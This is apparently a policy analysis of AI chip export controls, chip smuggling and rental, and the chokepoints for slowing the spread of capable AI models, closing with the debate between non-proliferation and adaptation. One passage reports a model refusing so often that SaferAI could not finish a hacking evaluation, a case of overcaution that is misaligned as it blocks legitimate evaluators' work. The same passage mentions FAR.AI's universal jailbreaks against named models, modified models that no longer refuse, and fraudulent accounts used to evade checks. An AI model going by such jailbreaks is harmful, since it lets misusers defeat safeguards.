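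*After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations interview with the former US official Chris McGuire, draws on New York Times reporting about a company called Megaspeed. In November 2023, about three weeks after the United States announced its ban on chip sales to Chinese companies abroad, a newly created Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, then won a large commitment from Alibaba and borrowed billions of dollars to buy chips. Suppliers needed no licence to ship them because on paper Megaspeed was a Singapore company.

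The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list and American agents inspected a site in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, one of which may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the US trade blacklist, but companies can sell chips to Aivres without a licence because the controls don't cover Chinese firms inside the United States.

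Huang's account became more cautious between the two hearings that week. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares his written statements. Huang told the House that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge", and told the Senate, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". The Senate wording would still be accurate if investigators found that Megaspeed had diverted chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and has not publicly accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

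Huang did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed received. McGuire considers this the most important unanswered question, because nobody can judge the damage without the number. The government may not be able to answer it, since the controls rely on exporters to investigate their own customers, and Nvidia earned money from every sale it did not question.

### Chips for rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could legally rent them in another country. Its engineers could train a model in a Malaysian data centre without leaving Beijing, then download the finished weights.

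Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025, of which about 9 million were available for rent. If Chinese companies rented only 5% of those, that would be 450,000, more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled.

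The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as one if their networks let them share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between buildings. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

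The rule also requires licences to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The rule therefore seems to have affected companies within weeks, at least those that expect inspections.

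It has two obvious gaps. Chinese companies may still use the computing power of more than 758 H100s for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. The same chips can train a language model, so someone has to check how they are used. Chinese companies can also build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

### The bills before Congress

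Congress had passed none of the main chip bills by 5 December 2026, but it was close to adding three of them to the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks secured a place for the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

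*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Companies would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, which could matter as much as the sales restrictions because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. The Chip Security Act concerns tracking chips after export. McGuire expects all three to pass by the end of the year.

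### China's share of the world's computing power

The controls' clearest achievement is that Chinese companies own a small part of the world's AI hardware.

| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, on chip owners | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones | Just over 5% of the world's AI computing power |
| Epoch AI, on smuggling | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
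| ChinaTalk, from supply | Imported, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips | About 2.7 million H100-equivalents |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | Computing that China's AI industry seems to need | About 2.8 million H100-equivalents |

The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which finds that China's share has been falling and is smaller than that of any of the largest American cloud companies. Counting smuggled chips makes China's share larger. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the total to about 1.9 million, or roughly 9% of the world's supply. The highest estimate would bring China's share to about 14%.

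The two larger figures come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of analyses whose authors did not share their results until both had finished. The analyst who estimated demand says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Even 2.8 million is a small share for the world's second-largest economy.

The controls may not have caused the shortage, since American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres and China's share might have fallen anyway. But Chinese companies have paid smugglers, rented chips abroad and sought permission to import millions of chips legally, which strongly suggests they wanted far more than they could get.

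### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei produced 507,000 units in 2024 and forecasts 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C. That looks like rapid growth in a domestic industry.

Many of the parts were foreign, however. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, from TSMC in violation of the export controls. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B one, so Huawei needed about 1.46 million dies for its 2025 output and at least 507,000 for its 2024 output. The TSMC dies could have covered both years with several hundred thousand to spare, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making some dies too. SemiAnalysis judges that Huawei would have made far fewer chips without the TSMC dies.

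The government has since tried to close this route by making chip factories responsible for checking their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is from China or another restricted country.

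Huawei's future output depends mainly on SMIC's factories and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. SMIC could make more dies, and Huawei could combine several weaker ones in a single package, an approach that TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) examines. But every package needs this memory, which is probably the tighter limit for now. Chinese memory makers are expanding production, which could ease the shortage in 2027 and 2028.

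### Did the controls slow China or help its chip industry?

In September 2023, when many people first learned that a Huawei phone contained an advanced SMIC chip, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were clearly failing. They worked at SemiAnalysis, which two years later described SMIC as "hampered by export controls". The early verdict was based on SMIC's ability to make an advanced chip at all. Making millions of them cheaply proved much harder, as it had for Soviet computer factories.

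Supporters of the controls point to that difficulty and to China's small share of computing power. The think tank IFP estimates that a training cluster built from the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip from the Blackwell generation, would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from Nvidia's best chips. IFP concludes that if China could buy the B30A, Chinese laboratories would have supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost, which they don't have now.

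Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) quotes his April comparison with the American telecommunications industry, which he said government policy had driven out of most of the world. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to buy Huawei's chips and adapt its software to them, and Huawei can use the income to improve its next chip. Huang has a motive to make this argument because Nvidia would earn a great deal from unrestricted sales, but the mechanism is plausible.

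Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, argues that Huang's claim that China already has all the manufacturing capacity it needs conflicts with his claim that Nvidia's chips are far better. If China can make what it needs, American sales won't keep it dependent for long, and if it can't, those sales would give it computing power it would otherwise lack. China had also been spending heavily on its chip industry for years before 2022, so some of Huawei's progress would have happened even without the controls.

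Both effects could be real, because controls may cause a shortage now and stronger competition later. Several developments would help to show which matters more:

- **Huawei's output without TSMC's dies.** Continued growth using SMIC's dies and Chinese memory would support Huang's argument. A fall would show that much of the apparent growth came from a leak.
- **Chinese buyers' choices when they can get Nvidia chips.** If legal H200s arrived in large numbers and Huawei's sales fell, the controls had probably been protecting Huawei. The January 2026 rule could have tested this, but too few chips arrived.
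- **The lag after February 2027.** If Chinese models fall further behind once the rental limit applies to existing data centres, rented chips were probably important to their progress.

The lag between Chinese and American models gives little evidence that the controls crippled China's laboratories. In November 2026, senators cited estimates that Chinese models were six to nine months behind, and some measurements of open-weight models give shorter lags. But the laboratories may have kept up partly through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, so the short lag could reflect gaps in the controls rather than a lack of need for computing power. Benchmarks also don't measure how many customers a company can serve, which a chip shortage may limit more than it limits Chinese companies' best test scores.

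The government's stated aim has also changed, from denying China advanced chips in the 2022 rule to ensuring that China's capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States in the January 2026 rule. The policy has so far achieved the later aim but only partly achieved the earlier one, because restricted chips reached China in very large numbers.

### Why the controls don't stop published weights from spreading

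The chip controls limit how much hardware a laboratory in China can use to train its next model. They have no effect on a model whose weights are already public, and American rules don't prevent most people outside China from renting a few dozen chips to run it.

Even the limit on rentals to Chinese companies allows a customer to run many copies of a finished model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a copy of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight fits on 35 of them, with some extra memory needed for the text it is processing. A customer could run roughly 20 copies at once and stay below the limit of about 758 H100s. Training a frontier model takes far more chips, so a limit low enough to prevent training can still permit this much use.

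The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but it exempted published ones. The November 2026 rule removed that control.

Chip controls can still delay proliferation by slowing the development of new models. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, so slowing those laboratories also delays when criminals elsewhere can download a more capable model. This benefit lasts only until someone outside China publishes an equivalent. American companies can buy all the chips they can afford, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was less than three months behind its Chinese rival.

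## Which points of control remain once parts are interchangeable

Besides restricting chips, governments and companies can act at other points in the supply chain, both before and after a model's release. Controls at each point stop some people but barely hinder others.

### Five tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is useful only if people can't easily get around it. The history of computers, drones and encryption suggests five tests:

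- There are few suppliers. A government can supervise three makers of high-bandwidth memory more easily than all the distributors that resell a transistor.
- There is no close substitute. When IBM tried to charge rivals for its PS/2 standard, they designed their own.
- The item is hard to copy. Encryption software could leave the United States as a file, while a computer had to cross a border.
- Its use is visible. American inspectors could confirm where an exported computer was, but not what it was calculating.
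- Small units don't add up to the forbidden amount. Limits on powerful computers lost much of their effect once buyers could link ordinary ones into a cluster.

How tight a control has to be depends on who is trying to get past it. A state that wants its own frontier model needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, but it can spend billions of dollars and wait years. A criminal group can do a lot with one good open-weight model, and 35 rented H100s are enough to run Kimi K3. An individual needs only an account with a provider, or a smaller model and a gaming graphics card to run it on.

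In the table below, "yes" means a point of control passes the test. The ratings are rough judgements, and new technology could change several of them.

| Point of control | Few suppliers | No close substitute | Hard to copy | Visible use | Small units don't add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chip factories and their equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Large training clusters | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
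| Unreleased weights | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| The decision to release | Partly | Partly | Only until release | Yes | Partly |
| Model repositories | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cloud providers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Accounts with closed providers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Chips after their first sale | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Synthetic DNA | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

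### Chip factories and large training clusters

Leading chip factories come closest to passing every test for a point of control. TSMC makes nearly all of the best AI chips, using machines that only ASML sells, and nobody could build such a factory in secret. American rules have effectively kept ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling advanced machines to Chinese customers, according to Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations*. Chinese factories can still make weaker chips on older machines, and their customers can use more of them.

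Control over chip factories works against states, because only states and very large companies try to make AI chips. It affects criminals indirectly, by slowing the laboratories whose models criminals download.

Large training clusters are also hard to hide. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect satellite images to reveal undeclared data centres easily. A government that knows where the clusters are can inspect them or require a licence for large training runs. These controls work only while developers have to put most of their chips in a few places.

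### Training over the internet

Decentralised training spreads the work over many small sites that communicate through the internet. The main difficulty is the amount of data they have to exchange. In the usual method, every site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and after each batch the sites combine their changes to keep the copies identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, each exchange would take about eight days over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. Training would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

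Researchers have greatly reduced this traffic. With a method called DiLoCo, each site can process up to 500 batches between exchanges and lose little performance. Sites can also round the numbers they send, or send only the most important ones. But performance falls as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight does as much harm as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same again, 10,000 sites would need about

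1.5^(ln 10,000 / ln 8) ≈ 6

times as much computation as a single data centre.

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. INTELLECT-1, a decentralised model with 10 billion weights, was trained on a trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^22 operations. By December 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used one to ten times as many operations, roughly a thousandth of what the largest centralised models had used.

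Covenant-72B, a later model, is near the top of that range. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants trained it, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, and judges it a standard model by 2023 or 2024 expectations. Anyone could join without permission, but Macrocosmos, the developer of a competing project, points out in *Orion-100B* that almost nobody could afford the hardware, which cost about $50 an hour.

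Macrocosmos trained its own 100-billion-weight model on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of a single centre. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls this the largest decentralised run ever announced. It may be the largest by number of weights, but it is very unlikely to be the largest by computation, because even at maximum speed 48 A100s would need about a year to perform as many operations as training Covenant-72B took.

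The computing power used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs has recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth won't prevent this, but doubts that volunteers can assemble enough chips this decade. Folding@home, a protein-simulation project and the largest volunteer computing effort so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak speed, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but not a frontier model of 2025. A decentralised project with enough money could overcome this shortage. The equipment behind the cryptocurrency Bitcoin, for example, is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a frontier run.

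Large companies are developing ways to train one model across distant sites. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a version of DiLoCo that does this even when the sites use different generations of chips. A state could use such methods to split a large training run among medium-sized data centres, which attract less attention than a single large one.

Some later stages of training are easier to divide among computers. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes an experiment in which Macs on home internet connections generate practice answers, and a single data-centre chip uses them to update the model's weights.

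Rules for large computing clusters should still cover most frontier training for the rest of the decade, but they won't cover models some way behind the frontier. Criminals gain little directly from this gap in coverage, because they can download a better model than they could train.

### Security of unreleased weights

Before release, a model's weights are stored in only a few places, but anyone with full access can copy them. A company can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network. At 10 megabits a second, copying weights the size of Kimi K3's (2,800 gigabytes) would take 26 days. That gives security staff time to notice, though a patient thief could copy the weights in small pieces.

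Hendrycks and colleagues want security that can stop well-funded terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders. They do not call for security against the most capable states, which they think could take years of extreme effort and would drive away talented foreign staff. They write that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals.

Most of the proposed measures for protecting model weights are ordinary. Companies would give access to the weights only to people who need it and require more than a password to log in. They would also vet employees more thoroughly, because an employee who believes that everyone should have the weights could publish them. Intelligence agencies would tell companies how foreign hackers work.

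If the main fear is that a model will become public, it is reasonable to focus security on terrorists and insiders, because a state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret. But the state's copy could leak, or the state could share it with a criminal group working on its behalf. Security also keeps a capability from spreading only until another developer publishes an equivalent model.

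### The decision to release

Only a few developers can publish a leading open-weight model, and each release is public. But any one of them can publish alone, so restraint works only if they all agree to it or their governments require it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement, drawing on the Biological Weapons Convention, not to publish models with the skills of an expert virologist.

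The White House has a voluntary programme that reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risks. The Next Web reports that the programme does not yet cover open-source models.

Compulsory licensing could close that gap, but it has drawbacks. According to an article in Lawfare, some government review will probably be necessary, but an arbitrary process with unclear standards may reward good relations with officials at least as much as safety. It could also harm American companies in their competition with China, and it would miss dangers from models that companies use only internally. An American licence would also not bind the Chinese laboratories that publish the strongest open-weight models.

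### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft rules that could give them a say in those releases. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of another 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI.

Companies need a licence to export restricted technology. The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

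- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max have more than two trillion weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The new draft rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so they would hardly affect the published versions of these models. The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the limit too and can't use the open-source exemption because it is closed, but foreigners could still use it online.

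The exemption does not clearly cover future releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests a company might need permission before it publishes its next large model. Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the temporary rules did not stop leading releases in the first weeks after they took effect.

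Partly to prevent misuse, the draft would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI. Rong also attributes much of the policy to the case of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus for at least $2 billion, but the Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026.

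A government that mainly fears losing valuable companies may be happy for them to publish model weights, since open releases attract foreign users. If it became more worried about hacking, it would already have a licensing procedure for refusing publication. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Refusing a licence would keep a model from criminals and individuals abroad, and from foreign states that could not steal it, but the Chinese state would still have access.

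### Repositories and cloud providers

After a model is released, the obvious place to remove it is the site that distributes it. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, but Casper and colleagues point out that existing copies stay in use.

Taking down published copies may be more effective against models modified to stop refusing requests, because a few accounts publish many of them. 10a Labs found that three accounts had published over half of the compressed copies. Takedowns would hinder a beginner who doesn't know where else to look, but a criminal group needs to find only one copy, and a state can strip out the refusals itself.

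Running a large model still takes hardware, which many users rent. A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and a company that runs the model for its customers can usually read their requests too. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China has about 15%, so the two governments could in principle set rules for roughly nine-tenths of it.

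Providers don't seem to use this power much. None refused Epoch AI's work on Firefox exploits, for example, though the team had called it a security exercise. The American limit on rentals to Chinese companies is far above what a criminal group needs to run one copy of Kimi K3. A limit of 35 H100s would require providers to check many universities and small businesses, and a group that wanted more copies could rent the chips for each one from a different provider.

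Cloud checks are therefore most useful against very large operations, such as an attempt to attack thousands of organisations at once. They don't affect an individual with a graphics card, who can use free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio to run compressed models at home.

Strict checks could also push customers to providers in countries with weaker rules. Gomes thinks more of them would stay where someone can audit their activity if governments also subsidised access to monitored clouds. People who want to avoid supervision would probably leave anyway.

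### Customer checks at closed providers

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are as well as what they ask. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a virologist could get help with dangerous pathogens after proving a legitimate need, while a new anonymous account could not. A provider could also close the accounts of people who keep trying to get around the safeguards and require another identity check before they return.

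The safeguards behind these checks vary in quality. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. Another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards for many kinds of request.

Identity checks work best against individuals, who usually have only their own identity to use. Criminal groups can buy access from illegal resellers, and states can create front companies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that a determined organisation might evade checks on a large scale.

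Hendrycks and colleagues propose presuming developers partly liable when someone uses their models to cause serious harm, which would give developers a stronger reason to improve their checks. But even perfect checks would restrict access only to skills that open-weight models don't yet have.

### Location checks on chips

It is hard to trace chips after their first sale, as the smuggling into China shows. A chip that could prove its location would make this easier. One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

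d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within four milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres. Network delays can make it appear farther away than it is, but never nearer. With signals from several servers, Hendrycks and colleagues expect to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

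Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could support location checks, so some existing chips might need only a software update. A chip in the wrong country could then slow down or switch itself off. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest chips that need regular permission to keep working, or that connect only to an approved list of other chips. They expect these features to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, not to replace export controls.

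Location checks can't show who is using a chip or what it is calculating. A data centre in Malaysia that secretly serves a Chinese company would pass, as long as the chips stayed there. A skilled attacker might also extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer the checks from somewhere else. Gomes lists further difficulties, including older chips, the number of devices to check and the protection of civil liberties.

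Nvidia opposes compulsory "kill switches" and hidden access in its chips. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that they would help hackers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, raises a different objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She doubts that such features would stop terrorists but thinks they might help verify agreements between the United States and China. The distinction is sensible because location checks can hinder a state that needs thousands of smuggled chips, but not someone who buys eight legally and keeps them at home.

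### Synthetic DNA and other physical inputs

Some harmful acts need materials that no model can supply. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus may need custom-made DNA, which specialised companies sell. Companies that screen their orders check the requested sequence against known dangerous ones and confirm that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

DNA is a physical product, and its supplier sees every order, so screening does well on several of the tests. Its main weakness is uneven coverage. A customer might go to a company that doesn't screen, split an order among companies so that none sees all of it, or make the DNA on a machine in their own laboratory. Screening would work better if every supplier had to do it and suppliers could compare suspicious orders.

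The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, favour controls of this kind because they work no matter where an attacker got the instructions. An attack also takes equipment and hands-on skill, so it can be stopped at several steps. Kapoor and Narayanan would also track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to test the controls for gaps by trying to get past them with AI.

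Screening is most useful against individuals and small groups, who have to buy what they need, whereas a state can make its own DNA. Hackers don't depend on a comparable supplier, because they mainly need a flaw that the victim has not fixed.

### The case for non-proliferation

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt and Wang, founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They argue that rival states can deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Terrorists, in their view, are too unpredictable to deter, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

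Their plan combines chip tracking, secure weights and safeguards on public services, so that if one measure fails, another can still work. They emphasise chips because chips are physical and computing power largely determines how capable a model is. They report a correlation of over 95% between training computation and benchmark performance.

They expect rivals to cooperate out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the United States helped secure its nuclear material and chemical weapons, because neither side wanted terrorists to get them. There are some signs that rivals have a similar interest in cooperating on AI. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts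 on whether the two countries could work together against misuse by non-state groups.

### The case for adaptation

Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but thinks that trying to prevent its spread indefinitely would be both ineffective and authoritarian. The argument depends on the difference between following the most advanced models and guarding against one particular skill, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can follow the most advanced models by watching the largest clusters, because frontier training keeps getting more expensive. Guarding against a particular skill is harder because the cost of that skill keeps falling.

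Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite shows that more computation produces better models. It does not show how much computation a given skill will need in five years, so it does not refute this argument.

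The earlier formula for falling costs gives a rough idea of how much time a control can buy. If a control makes a capability k times as expensive for an attacker, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, the delay in years is

ln k / ln g

When the attacker's cost falls fivefold each year (g = 5), doubling that cost delays the attacker by about five months, and multiplying it by ten delays them by about 17 months. For an older capability with g = 1.7, doubling the cost adds a delay of about 16 months. These delays don't apply to someone who can download the finished model and already has the hardware to run it.

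Toner calls the time between a skill's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use this time to help power grid and water system operators improve their security, and to build the best models' skills into widely used defensive software. Against biological threats, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses.

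Toner also supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer. Keeping new models private for a while delays the spread, and better forecasts let defenders start sooner. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued for more adaptation. They argued that control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

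Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about government power. They accept that restricting the most advanced systems may help in the short run. But open-weight models are only months behind, so governments that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open releases and even rented access to capable models. Each new generation of models would lead to demands for further powers. Relying on a single chokepoint would also leave society badly prepared if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

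Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that automatically finds flaws in code. Such programs have long searched code on a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them and made software safer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet was painful, with teenagers taking major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risks from AI. The precedent is imperfect because those programs only find flaws, while an AI agent can also carry out other stages of an attack.

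### Where the two sides still disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on how fast AI will advance. Faster progress gives defenders less time to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can control without drastic policies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that AI progress has strict speed limits, and argues that society should prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate.

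Toner accepts that adaptation could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. A new technique could also, without warning, make models that are already public much better at hacking. But a policy of restricting new releases would fail in that case too, because the dangerous models would already be in circulation.

Supporters of non-proliferation can reply that an imperfect control can still be worthwhile, especially when it prevents an irreversible release. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such restrictions burden companies and users who have done nothing wrong, and want supporters to say in advance which powers they would refuse to give governments.

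Adaptation is also difficult in practice because it requires legislators, agencies, companies and local institutions to act together, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan think this helps explain why governments have invested so little in it.

Supporters and critics of non-proliferation may disagree less than it seems. Toner finds that many people who call for non-proliferation actually want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop the theft of weights and give defenders a head start. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to want lasting controls, but Toner is open to each element of their plan as part of a broader strategy.

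The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can act. The four-to-seven-month lag in hacking capabilities is long enough to update a web browser many times, but may be too short for a hospital to get one change to a scanner approved.
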